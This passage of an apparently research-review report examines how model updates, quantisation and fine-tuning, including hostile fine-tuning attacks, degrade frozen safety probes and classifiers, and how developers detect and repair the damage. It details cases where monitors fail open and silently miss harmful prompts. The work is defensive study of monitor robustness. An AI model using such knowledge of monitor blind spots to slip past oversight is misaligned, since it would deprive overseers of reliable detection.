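Directional drift shifts every embedding by nearly the same vector. Scaling the embeddings back to length 1 makes the shift slightly different for each text, but the differences are tiny when the direction is random. AUROC should therefore barely change, even at σ = 0.15, yet the paper reports that it fell close to 0.50, as it did with the other kinds of drift. The paper also reports that subspace drift did slightly more damage than Gaussian drift at the largest sizes, although Gaussian drift turns the embeddings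 several times as far and so would be expected to do more. The reported result is possible if the classifier head relies heavily on features that vary little.

The cliff does not fit independent noise either. If the scores in each class are roughly normal, and the noise in the score is n times as large as their original spread, AUROC falls from its old value a to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) / √(1 + n²)).

At σ = 0.01, AUROC falls by at most 5% from 0.85, so n is at most about 0.65. The noise grows in proportion to σ, so at σ = 0.02 n is at most 1.3 and AUROC should still be at least 0.74. At σ = 0.028 it should be at least 0.69, but the researchers report 0.4975. Scores that are not quite normal would change these numbers somewhat, but under the formula AUROC falls gradually rather than abruptly as σ increases.

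Their explanation for the cliff also predicts a much milder effect. They assume that a typical score lies 1 away from the boundary and calculate a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at σ = 0.02, just below the value of 3 at which they say classification breaks down. But their ratio compares squared quantities, so the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√2.79 ≈ 0.6. Normally distributed noise of that size would flip only about 5% of verdicts at that distance from the boundary.

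The published formulas therefore do not seem to produce the published results. The code may differ from the formulas, for example by drawing a new direction for each text or by processing the drifted embeddings differently from the training embeddings.

### Two models that differ in more than tuning

Sahoo's team also concludes that instruction tuning makes a model's embeddings about 20% harder to classify. One of their measures, the silhouette score, compares each text's distance from its own class with its distance from the other class. It fell 19%, from 0.245 for the base model to 0.198 for the instruction-tuned one. The share of texts closer to the centre of the wrong class rose from 12.3% to 18.7%.

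However, the instruction-tuned model also has nearly seven times as many parameters. Any of these differences could come from its size, its longer embeddings or other details of its training. A fair comparison would use the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. The gap in robustness was small. At the largest drift, AUROC fell by 39.2% for the base model and 41.2% for the instruction-tuned model.

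The stated embedding sizes are doubtful too. The paper gives 896 features for Qwen3-0.6B and 1,024 for Qwen3-4B, but Qwen's published configuration file for Qwen3-4B lists 2,560. Qwen lists 1,024 for the family's 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model. The researchers may have used different models from the ones they name, shortened the vectors or misreported their length. If the embeddings did have 2,560 features, Gaussian drift of 0.02 would turn them by about 45°, even further from the claimed 1°.

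### What survives

The researchers acknowledge that their formulas may not resemble real updates, and they say the size of drift in production systems is unknown. The simulation therefore can't show that a routine update breaks a classifier, or that 1° of drift is enough to break one.

Two of its warnings are valid even without the disputed numbers, because they follow from the arithmetic of a linear head. Embedding changes that differ from text to text can destroy the ranking of harmful and harmless texts, and a frozen classifier can make wrong decisions with high confidence. The advice to test each new version on labelled texts is therefore sound. But a broken classifier may not show the collapse in AUROC that Sahoo's team describes. In the largest failure that Shire and Kim measured on a real update of a language model, a frozen probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while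 its AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

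## What real model updates do to frozen classifiers

In 2026 several researchers trained a classifier head on one version of a model, applied it unchanged to a later version, and measured how much worse it performed. Nearly all of them used language models' hidden states. No one seems to have published an equivalent test for purpose-built embedding models.

The findings on activation probes apply only partly to classifiers built on embedding models. A linear head computes its score the same way on either kind of encoder, and some embedding models, such as NV-Embed, are language models with further training, so the same failures can occur, but they may be more or less frequent. Most probes read a middle layer, while a developer who uses an embedding model gets its final output. Many embedding models return vectors of length 1, so a change in length can't shift the scores. Vendors also tend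 to publish a new embedding model under a new name, so developers have some choice about when to switch. The percentages below therefore apply only to activation probes.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan trained linear heads on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. One set of heads detected harmful requests, another detected personal data, and a third detected high-stakes situations in synthetic prompts. A fourth set, which Duan calls a refusal monitor, separated unsafe prompts from harmless ones that only sound unsafe. Each head used the model's activations at the prompt's last token, taken from one of six layers. Duan then altered the models in up to twelve ways and scored the same test prompts again with the old heads, which gave 2,520 comparisons.

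The alterations were of two broad kinds, quantisation and LoRA. The quantised versions stored each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The LoRA versions added the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to an original weight matrix W, so the model computed with W + BA. A developer can store BA separately or merge it into W. QLoRA trains B and A on top of a quantised model.

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
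|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all types | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, stored separately | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

With any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, not just 0.05, fewer than 7% of the quantisation results counted as large drops, compared with more than 35% for each type of fine-tuning. Stored and merged corrections did almost identical damage to the same heads, so the damage came from the change in the weights, not from how the model was served.

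It is less certain that QLoRA does more damage than LoRA. Duan trained QLoRA only on safety data, while the LoRA figures average over general, safety and privacy training, so the extra damage could come from the training data instead of the quantised base.

The study is also smaller than its number of comparisons suggests. All 1,680 fine-tuning results come from four sets of trained corrections per model, and each head appears in five versions trained on overlapping data. The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is far too wide to be chance, but the 43% figure could easily be quite different with other models and training data.

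### Some monitors are more fragile than others

Across all updates, the share of comparisons with a large drop ranged from 8% for the refusal monitor to 57% for personal data. These rates include quantisation, which made up a third of the comparisons but caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. Rates for fine-tuning alone can be estimated from Duan's totals.

| Monitor | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuning only | Median loss of recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
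|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 57.1% | 82–86% | 6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 50–54% | 10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | 31% | 11.7 points |
| Refusal | 7.9% | 8–12% | 3.3 points |

After fine-tuning, personal-data monitors usually showed a large drop in performance, and harmful-request monitors did about half the time. Duan suggests that the presence of a phone number or address is a fine detail, encoded in directions where the hidden states vary little, so fine-tuning easily displaces it. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to rewrite text containing personal data, but that can't fully explain the drop, because the personal-data monitors lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUROC after all three updates in a follow-up test.

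The last column uses a new threshold for each updated model, so it measures lost separation between classes, not a misplaced threshold. The high-stakes monitor lost the most recall even though its median AUROC fell by only 0.014. These recall figures are rough because the test sets held about 150 harmless prompts at most, so a 1% false-positive rate allowed one false alarm.

The refusal monitor's stability may not generalize. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also used the XSTest prompts, with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on refusals. According to Shire and Kim, ordinary probes in that experiment lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC after LoRA. Duan's median loss for the refusal monitor was half a point. The results differ greatly despite the same prompts and a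 shared base model, so the ranking in the table may partly reflect the fine-tunes that Duan chose.

### A signal that moves

Retraining a head shows whether an update erased the signal or only moved it, since a new head can use only information still in the embeddings. Duan retrained heads in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so in most cases the signal had moved. If an update lowers AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85, recovering 98.1% of the loss brings it back to 0.948.

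Post-training can even make the information easier to use. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), new heads made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of the OLMo-3 language models than on the base model, regardless of the number of training labels. However, these heads detected true statements rather than harm.

In at least one case, retraining did not fully restore a probe's performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe retrained at each stage fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered only about half of the loss. The model may have lost the remaining information, or a linear probe may no longer be able to read it. This probe tracked the state set up in a prompt, so the result may not apply to harm detection, but it is a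 reason not to assume that a retrained head will always return to its old performance.

### Stable AUROC, wrong threshold

Shire and Kim tested updates that model makers had released. They trained linear heads to detect harmful prompts, set each head's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and froze the heads and thresholds. They then ran new prompts through the old and new models. They counted a head as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and as failing open if the rate fell by at least half.

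The 18 results cover 16 pairs of public models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Several pairs start from a base model, trained only to predict text. Its maker turns it into a chat model by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, usually followed by training on people's preferences. The last column gives the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it.

| Update | Results | Failed closed | Failed open | Change in false-positive rate |
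|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to chat model | 8 | 7 | 0 | × 1.6 to 17.4 |
| Base model to newer base model | 1 | 1 | 0 | × 3.2 |
| Chat model to newer chat model | 4 | 1 | 1 | × 0.06 to 2.3 |
| Base model to supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 0 | × 5.9 |
| Later post-training steps | 4 | 0 | 0 | × 0.8 to 1.1 |

AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, and by Duan's criteria none of the 18 heads needed attention.

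In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when the base model Mistral 7B v0.1 was replaced by its chat version. A service with a million harmless prompts a day would have gone from about 10,000 false alarms to about 151,000. (The 17.4 in the table is slightly higher than the ratio of these rates because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) Detection also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1% of harmful prompts, as it did in the other nine heads that failed closed.

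The next Mistral release had the opposite effect. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the chat model, detection at a fixed threshold fell from 0.738 to 0.365, and the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value. AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. A developer who tracked only user complaints would probably have welcomed this update, even though the head now missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts. The release also changed how the model encodes word positions and how far back its attention reaches, and Shire and Kim did not test those changes separately. One case is also not enough to estimate how often updates fail open.

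Eleven failures in 18 probably overstates the risk of a routine update. Eight of the results compare a base model with its chat version, a switch few developers would make while a classifier is in use. Four results compare successive chat releases, which is closer to practice, and two of those heads failed. In one of these failures, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the prompt format gained a block of default text at the same time as the weights changed, and the study's results don't show which change moved the scores. A change to a hidden system message might be enough to make a classifier's threshold unreliable.

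Small neural networks on the same hidden states also failed closed in seven of the nine results where Shire and Kim tried them, compared with eight for the linear heads. Hardware differences do not explain the failures, since moving one model to another type of graphics processor, with its weights unchanged, altered the false-positive rate by less than 0.3%.

A looser threshold gives some protection. At a 5% false-positive target, five heads failed closed and one failed open. Another five counted as failures only at the 1% target, where their false-positive rates had roughly doubled or tripled. At 5%, they still flagged 1.6 to 1.8 times as many harmless prompts as before.

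The average can also hide problems with particular kinds of prompt. After the update from Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, the head's false-positive rate rose by only 17% on general test prompts, but its false alarms more than doubled on XSTest's harmless questions, which contain alarming words.

### The mean and spread of harmless scores

To find out what had changed, Shire and Kim described the scores of harmless prompts by two numbers, their mean μ and standard deviation σ. Writing 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, they moved every old score x to

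x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

and counted how many of the moved scores reached the frozen threshold. This gives the false-positive rate that would result if the update had only shifted and stretched the scores, with every prompt keeping its place in the order.

In the earlier example, harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.326. If the mean becomes 0.8 and the standard deviation 1.2, the threshold is only (2.326 − 0.8)/1.2 = 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and about 10% of harmless prompts reach it. Changing only the mean would give 6.4%, and changing only the standard deviation would give 2.6%. The researchers moved the real scores and did not assume a normal distribution.

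The 63 comparisons mentioned earlier, of which the model got 57 right to within a factor of 1.5, come from the second group of updates. Shire and Kim wrote down their predictions for this group before seeing the results. The count somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because in 41 of the 63 the rate moved by less than a factor of 1.5, and a model that always predicted no change would have got those right. Among the 22 that moved more, the two-number model was right in 17 and a shift alone in nine. In the first group, where most rates had moved, the two-number model was right in 103 of 120 comparisons and a shift alone in 32, so the spread clearly matters as well as the mean.

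The model explains the false-positive rate only after the fact, because the new mean and standard deviation come from the same prompts on which that rate was measured. It covers only harmless prompts and does not estimate how many attacks the head still catches.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Duan found large AUROC losses after fine-tuning, while Shire and Kim found almost none but saw thresholds fail. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Duan did not report false-positive rates at a frozen threshold, so the study could not detect the failures Shire and Kim describe. Frozen thresholds may well have failed in many of Duan's cases too, including the quantised models that look safe in the first table.

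The kind of update also differs, but that can't fully explain the difference in results. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a Mistral model with LoRA nine times, and the median loss of AUROC was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's 0.037. They say they can't explain the gap because the models, data, tasks and amounts of training all differed.

Differences in how the heads read the model probably contribute:

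- **Layer.** Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers they saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. Duan averaged over six fixed layers, good and bad.
- **Pooling.** Duan read the last token, and Shire and Kim averaged over many. When they repeated the second group of tests with the last token, three of nine heads changed category, with two now failing open. One lost 0.048 in AUROC, just short of Duan's cut-off. That rerun also chose new layers, and the three heads were those whose prompt format had changed, so pooling may not be the only cause.
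- **Regularisation**, a penalty that keeps a head's weights small. Shire and Kim tuned theirs and settled on a strong one. With the much weaker default setting of a common software library, the largest loss of AUROC at any layer rose from 0.106 to 0.157.
- **Training data.** Duan's heads each had at most about 600 training prompts, and Shire and Kim's had 3,200. A head with thousands of features and only 600 examples can more easily come to rely on minor features that an update disturbs.

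The studies agree that the content of the fine-tuning matters. In Duan's follow-up test, harmful-request monitors deteriorated mainly after safety training and lost only 0.017 after privacy training. Shire and Kim found a similar pattern for thresholds. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the false-positive rate averaged at most 1.6 times its target, even at the worst layer. After fine-tuning on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, it reached 10 to 21 times the target. More training did not do more damage, and the worst results came after only 25 steps. Shire and Kim trained each version once, so some of this could be chance. If the pattern holds, updates that make a language model safer are the most likely to degrade its safety classifier.

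### The first round of fine-tuning does the most damage

In Shire and Kim's results for the OLMo-2 model, supervised fine-tuning of the base model multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9, and the two later training steps raised it by about 5% each. The first step also introduced a chat format, which may account for some of the increase, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in other OLMo models, using a separate probe fitted after each training stage. The probes' directions differed by 34° to 44° between the base model and the later stages, but by less than 4° among the later stages.

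Shire and Kim also summarise two anonymous studies from October 2026. In *Fighting the Drift*, most of the gap between frozen and retrained probes appeared after the supervised stage. In *The Base Case*, probes kept ranking prompts correctly, but a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate drifted. It drifted less when the model had already been through post-training. Updates to a finished chat model should therefore do less harm than the step from a base model to a chat model, though the fail-open Mistral release was also an update to a finished chat model.

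A head can still work after the direction from safe to unsafe prompts changes substantially. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained heads on four base models and applied them to the chat versions and to reasoning models. The maker of the reasoning models had fine-tuned the same base models on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

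Geometry explains much of this. The cosine formula for rotated clusters predicts that a frozen head keeps 82% of the distance between the classes after a 35° turn. The heads in the reasoning models kept 88 to 98%, more than the formula predicts, probably because some of the turn was in directions that don't affect the head's output. AUROC also changes little when it is already high. For two classes three standard deviations apart, a 35° turn lowers AUROC only from 0.983 to 0.959, but it lowers detection at a 1% false-positive rate from 75% to 55%.

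The thresholds in Tsatsos's experiment were less stable than the rankings. At the default threshold, the heads wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of a set of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, which was already poor filtering, and 38 to 68% after the update to reasoning models.

Hostile fine-tuning can do more harm. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested frozen probes on Llama 3.1 8B after attacks that fine-tuned the model on a small number of examples. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942 across layers and runs. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 0.813, so in the worst case access to the model's hidden states added almost nothing to the probe's performance.

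### Compression

Duan's results suggest that quantisation is nearly harmless, but they concern only AUROC. *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression*, another anonymous study described by Shire and Kim, also measured how often a probe flags prompts at a fixed threshold. The flag rate fell under 2:4 pruning, which sets two of every four weights to zero. After compression, a classifier can therefore still rank prompts well but flag too few of them. The study also found that a probe can keep its AUROC when the compressed model no longer refuses harmful requests reliably.

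Bakker and Louizos likewise report that quantisation degraded ordinary probes more than probes that use each prompt's distances to a fixed set of examples. Quantising an encoder probably does less damage than fine-tuning it, but the old threshold may no longer hold.

### Embedding services that keep the same name

A developer who uses an embedding model through an API may not know whether it has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) lists what can change in a text-generation service while its name stays the same, including the weights, the tokeniser, the quantisation and the software that runs the model. All of these could also affect an embedding service, but the study did not measure any embedding services.

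The available evidence on embedding services is anecdotal. In *Have there been changes in text-embedding-ada-002-v2?*, a 2023 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes embedding about 100 Dutch sentences in April and again some months later under the same model name, and getting much worse clustering results the second time. In the embedding of the first sentence the user checked, 30 numbers had changed sign and one differed by a factor of 54.

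Those figures suggest a small change. Numbers close to zero change sign easily, and a small shift in one can produce an enormous ratio. If the 1,536 numbers in such a vector are roughly normally distributed around zero, the share that change sign is the angle between the two vectors divided by 180°. Thirty sign changes then imply an angle of about 3.5°, or a cosine similarity of 0.998. For a linear head with a weight vector of length 10, a change of that size could move a score by at most 0.6, or by about 0.02 if its direction were random. It would matter mainly if it moved the scores of many texts in the same direction.

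Still, 3.5° is more than the ordinary variation between calls, at least in a later model. In *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, a forum user who repeatedly sent the same text to text-embedding-3-small got cosine similarities of at least 0.999997, or angles of at most about 0.14°. The difference in the Dutch sentences' embeddings may have come from a changed model, different serving software or a mistake in the code of the user who embedded them.

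In a similar report from March 2026, *Has text-embedding-3-small changed?*, a user describes quite different results for short English phrases on 26 and 29 March and asks how to pin a version. Someone replied that the embedding models had not changed in quite some time and that the user should look for changes in their own code. This report is also hard to settle because neither side posted vectors that would show whether the model had changed.

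Pinning the model version would not have helped much. The page for OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large*, the encoder behind LionGuard 2, lists a single undated snapshot with the same name as the model. Developers can't request the version from a particular day, so they can prove that the embeddings have changed only if they saved some old ones to compare.

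## How to detect and repair a classifier that an update has broken

A developer can find most broken classifiers by running about 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated encoder, and can often repair them by using the same prompts to reset the threshold. Neither step requires new labels. Nearly all the measurements come from activation probes on language models with at most 9 billion parameters. The same steps work for a classifier head on a purpose-built embedding model, but no one seems to have published success rates for that case.

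### Checks and what they need

Shire and Kim tried several checks on 156 combinations of model update, dataset and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if the head had failed closed or failed open, as it had in about 103 of them. A good check flags the damaged combinations and no others.

| Check | Texts needed | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | Stored harmless prompts | 47.9% | Over 89.8% |
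| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Stored harmless prompts | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | Stored harmless prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count at the threshold | Stored harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| AUROC | Labelled harmful and harmless prompts | 1.9% | 100% |

The table omits the easiest check, watching average confidence on live traffic, because a broken classifier can stay confident. In the simulation by Sahoo and colleagues, verdicts that the broken classifier gave with 90% confidence were right only 56% of the time. A drop in average confidence also doesn't show whether the classifier now flags too much or too little.

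Average thresholded confidence is a refinement that counts how many texts pass a preset confidence level. It flagged fewer than half of the damaged cases, but it ranked damaged cases above undamaged ones slightly better than the estimated-rate check did. A more sensitive alarm limit would probably have caught more of the damaged cases.

Another easy check compares the old and new embeddings directly. Shire and Kim used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether texts that were similar to one another in the old model are still similar in the new one. A value of 1 means the pattern of similarities is identical. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3 as the base model, the measure never fell below 0.993 at any layer, even though the head's false-positive rate more than tripled. In the worst case, the Mistral update that multiplied false alarms by about 17, the lowest value was still 0.918.

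This is largely because the measure depends only on the pattern of similarities between embeddings, so it ignores any shift, uniform stretch or rotation applied to all of them. Those same changes move a frozen head's scores. An update could rotate every embedding by 90° and leave the head at chance while the measure stayed at exactly 1.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the opposite fault, because it can raise an alarm when the false-positive rate has changed little. It compares the old and new scores of the same harmless prompts and finds the largest gap between their cumulative curves, which show what share of prompts score below each value. The gap counts even if it occurs far below the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and the usual 5% significance level, a gap of about 6 percentage points raises an alarm. If the scores are normally distributed, moving every score up by 0.16 standard deviations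 is enough to produce that gap, although it raises a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.5%.

False alarms matter more when most updates are harmless, as they may well be in practice. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates do damage. At the rates in the table, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would flag all or nearly all of those 10, along with about 41 of the 90 harmless updates. The estimated-rate check would flag about nine damaging updates and nine harmless ones.

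The AUROC check needs the most labels and flagged the fewest cases, two of the 156. Shire and Kim's rule, built from Duan's criteria, raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. The check is still worth running because it detects a different fault. An update can mix up the order of harmful and harmless texts, as it often did in Duan's study, and then no new threshold can restore the old performance.

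A developer with dozens of heads may want to know which to check first. Duan trained a model to predict each head's loss of AUROC from the kind of update, the layer and the geometry of the old embeddings, before anyone runs the updated encoder. For kinds of update not in its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real losses, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. A developer can use the model to decide the order of the checks but still has to run them, because it doesn't predict anything about thresholds.

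### The estimated-rate check

The estimated-rate check uses four numbers: the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the stored harmless prompts' scores before the update, and the corresponding μ₁ and σ₁ after it. If the scores are normally distributed, the share above the threshold T follows from these numbers. The check divides the new share by the old one:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

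Shire and Kim averaged G over five versions of each head and raised an alarm if the average was at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Suppose harmless prompts scored −4 on average before the update, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the threshold is −0.5. The threshold is then 3.5/1.5 = 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.98% of harmless prompts reach it. After the update, the mean is −4.6 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so the threshold is 4.1/1.4 = 2.93 standard deviations above the mean, and only 0.17% of harmless prompts reach it. G is 0.17, so the check flags the classifier as failing open.

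The developer could instead count the prompts that reach the threshold. At a 1% rate, however, that count depends on about ten prompts out of 1,000, while the estimate uses all of them. But the estimate assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is only roughly true. The two methods did about equally well, and a developer who has the scores can easily run both.

The check's success rate varied between updates. Between Qwen2.5's base and chat models, it caught only about a third of damaged layers. After fine-tuning on general instructions, it caught 11%, though fewer than two layers were damaged on average. Most false-positive rates in these cases had changed by less than a factor of two, so the check seems to miss mainly marginal damage. At the layers a developer would have chosen, it caught 86% of damaged cases.

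### Resetting the threshold

To reset the threshold, the developer scores the stored harmless prompts with the updated encoder and the old head, then picks the score that only the top 1% reach. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Any single reset is less exact because, with 1,000 prompts, chance typically leaves the true rate about 0.3 percentage points above or below 1%.

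A reset does not restore lost detection. After the worst Mistral update, the reset brought false alarms back from 15% to about 1%, but detection fell from 79% to 35%, somewhat below the head's 40% before the update. In most of the other cases, detection stayed close to its old level or rose. None of the nine cases had failed open, so they give no direct evidence of how much detection a reset recovers after such an update.

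The stored prompts must come from the same population as those that set the original threshold. According to Shire and Kim's summary, the anonymous study *The Base Case* found that harmless inputs from a different population left the rate off target. A developer also needs to keep the prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used with a new encoder.

A developer can also use live traffic instead of stored prompts, by noting what share of all traffic the old threshold flagged and setting the new threshold to flag the same share. This doesn't require measuring a false-positive rate. When the share of harmful prompts was the same before and after the update, the method produced false-positive rates of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target.

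Setting the new threshold to flag the same share of traffic as the old one fails when the share of harmful prompts changes. Suppose one prompt in 100 was harmful before the update, and the old threshold caught 40% of harmful prompts and flagged 1% of harmless ones, for a total of 1.39% of traffic. If five prompts in 100 are harmful after the update, a threshold that still flags 1.39% of traffic can catch at most 28% of them. In Shire and Kim's test of this situation, detection fell to between 20.5 and 22.9% on the dataset where heads had originally caught about 40%.

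### Re-estimating averages and spreads

If the classifier head takes standardised features as input, the developer can run the old training texts through the new encoder and recompute each feature's average and standard deviation, while keeping the head's weights and threshold. This corrects the error if the update shifted every embedding by the same amount or stretched individual features, but it can't undo a rotation.

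With the original training texts, half of them harmful, the repair produced false-positive rates of 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. Re-estimating the averages alone accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement. With ordinary traffic, of which 1% was harmful, false-positive rates after the repair were 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and 22 to 24 times on the other. In eight of the nine cases, they were worse than with no repair.

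The overshoot would occur even if the encoder had not changed. Suppose a single feature averages 0 for harmless texts and 3 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Over a training set with equal numbers of both, it averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.8. A threshold at 2.33 on the original scale flags 1% of harmless texts and becomes (2.33 − 1.5)/1.8 = 0.46 after standardisation. If the developer then recomputes the average and standard deviation from harmless texts only, they become 0 and 1, so the threshold falls to 0.46 on the original scale and flags 32% of harmless texts.

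### Mapping new embeddings back to old ones

If the developer has both the old and the new embeddings of the same texts, a third option is to learn a map from the new embeddings to the old ones. The classifier head then takes the mapped embeddings as input, and neither the head nor its threshold changes. Learning the map requires no labels, and the same map can be used for every head on that encoder.

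Let xᵢ be the new embedding of text i and yᵢ the old one, each with its average subtracted. A ridge map is the matrix A that minimises

Σ ‖A xᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖²,

where the second term keeps the entries of A small. This matters because a map between vectors of 1,024 numbers has about a million entries, and a developer may have only a thousand texts to fit them.

An orthogonal Procrustes map is more restricted. It allows only rotations and reflections, so it preserves all distances between texts. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, give the standard two-step solution. Place the new embeddings in the columns of a matrix X and the old ones in the columns of Y:

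1. Compute the product YXᵀ and its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, which splits the product into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, with reflections allowed.
2. Drop the stretch. The map is Q = UVᵀ.

Maystre's group also proved a limit on the error of such a map when the update roughly preserves the dot products between texts. If those products have changed by δ (as a root mean square) and the embeddings have D features, the average squared distance between the mapped and old embeddings is at most √(2D) · δ. For 1,024 features and δ = 0.001, this gives 0.045, or a typical distance of about 0.2. This limit is too loose to protect a threshold, because a distance of 0.2 could move the score by up to 2 in the earlier example of two nearby embeddings. But it describes the worst case, and real maps may do much better.

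The same researchers tested frozen classifiers on retrained embeddings, though these embeddings represented films and were learned from viewers' ratings. They trained logistic regressions to recognise 19 genres, retrained the embeddings on later months of ratings, and mapped the new embeddings back to the original space. The orthogonal map gave a higher AUROC than an unrestricted linear one. Three methods that kept the versions compatible during training did better than either map. Only the encoder's maker can use those methods, so a developer who relies on another company's encoder would have to ask that company to use them.

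An orthogonal map can't undo a change in the spread of the embeddings, and such a change often shifts false-positive rates. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) addresses this for search databases by scaling each feature separately after applying the orthogonal map. The same scaling might help a safety classifier keep its threshold, but that would need testing.

### Two verdicts on mapping back

Duan recommends mapping as the default repair. Of the 216 cases tested, 111 had lost enough AUROC to need repair, and mapping repaired all of them. Heads that detect personal data had lost the most, and they returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of texts made performance worse, so the improvement came from the real correspondence between the two versions.

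Shire and Kim got a much less encouraging result. They fitted both kinds of map on stored harmless prompts in three groups of nine cases, then measured the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold. The first group covers seven updates, two of them also tested on a second dataset, and the other groups cover nine updates each. The table shows how many of the nine cases in each group had a false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from the target.

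| Group of updates | Ridge map | Orthogonal Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly base model to chat model | 9 | 6 |
| Chat-model releases and post-training steps | 9 | 4 |
| Shire and Kim's own fine-tunes | 9 | 3 |

The two findings are compatible because they rest on different measures. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. A map can meet that standard and still leave all the scores slightly too high. If scores are normally distributed, raising every score by 0.3 standard deviations increases a 1% false-positive rate to 2.1%. Shire and Kim's mapped heads all kept an acceptable AUROC by a version of Duan's criteria, but so did the same heads without mapping, which means there was nothing to repair by this measure.

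It is less clear why the ridge map did worse. One plausible explanation is that the penalty shrinks the mapped embeddings and bunches the scores together, but Shire and Kim's prediction about the spread of the mapped scores failed. The texts used for fitting may also matter. In a separate test, Shire and Kim fitted a ridge map on harmful and harmless prompts together, and at the chosen layer it was not clearly worse than no repair for any of seven updates.

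Mapping therefore makes sense when AUROC has fallen, but the developer must also reset the threshold afterwards. According to Shire and Kim, the anonymous study *Fighting the Drift* found that mapping closed much of the gap to a retrained head, but sometimes levelled off below the retrained head's performance or did worse than the frozen head.

### Describing texts by their similarity to anchors

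The repairs so far start after the update. A developer can also build the head so that it depends less on the encoder's coordinates. Bakker and Louizos choose a few hundred fixed example texts, called anchors, and describe every text by its angle to each of them. With anchors a₁ … a_k and embeddings h, the head reads the k numbers

r(x) = [∠(h(x), h(a₁)), …, ∠(h(x), h(a_k))].

These angles stay the same if an update rotates or uniformly stretches the whole space and the developer embeds the anchors again, but they change if the update shifts every embedding by the same vector.

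The table gives the range of average losses in AUROC, in points, over four kinds of fine-tuning in their experiment with refusals.

| Head | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one layer | 8.0–9.8 | 4.8–8.1 |
| Anchored, one layer | 4.0–7.4 | 6.5–13.0 |
| Anchored, six layers joined | 3.3–4.2 | 0.1–1.2 |

The version that joins six layers is clearly the most robust, but the anchors may not be the main reason. With a single layer, anchors improved results on the smaller model and worsened them on the larger one. The comparison has no standard head that reads all six layers, so it can't separate the effect of joining layers from the effect of anchors. This matters to users of embedding services, who can usually use only the single-layer version because the service returns one final vector.

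The figures above use the anchors' original embeddings. Re-embedding the anchors with the updated model should have helped if the updates were mainly rotations. It roughly halved the single-layer head's losses on the larger model, for example from 13.0 to 6.7 points. For the six-layer head, it made little difference in some cases and increased the loss in others, in one case from 3.6 to 6.5 points. These results cover only AUROC, so an anchored head needs the same threshold checks as any other.

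### Retraining the head

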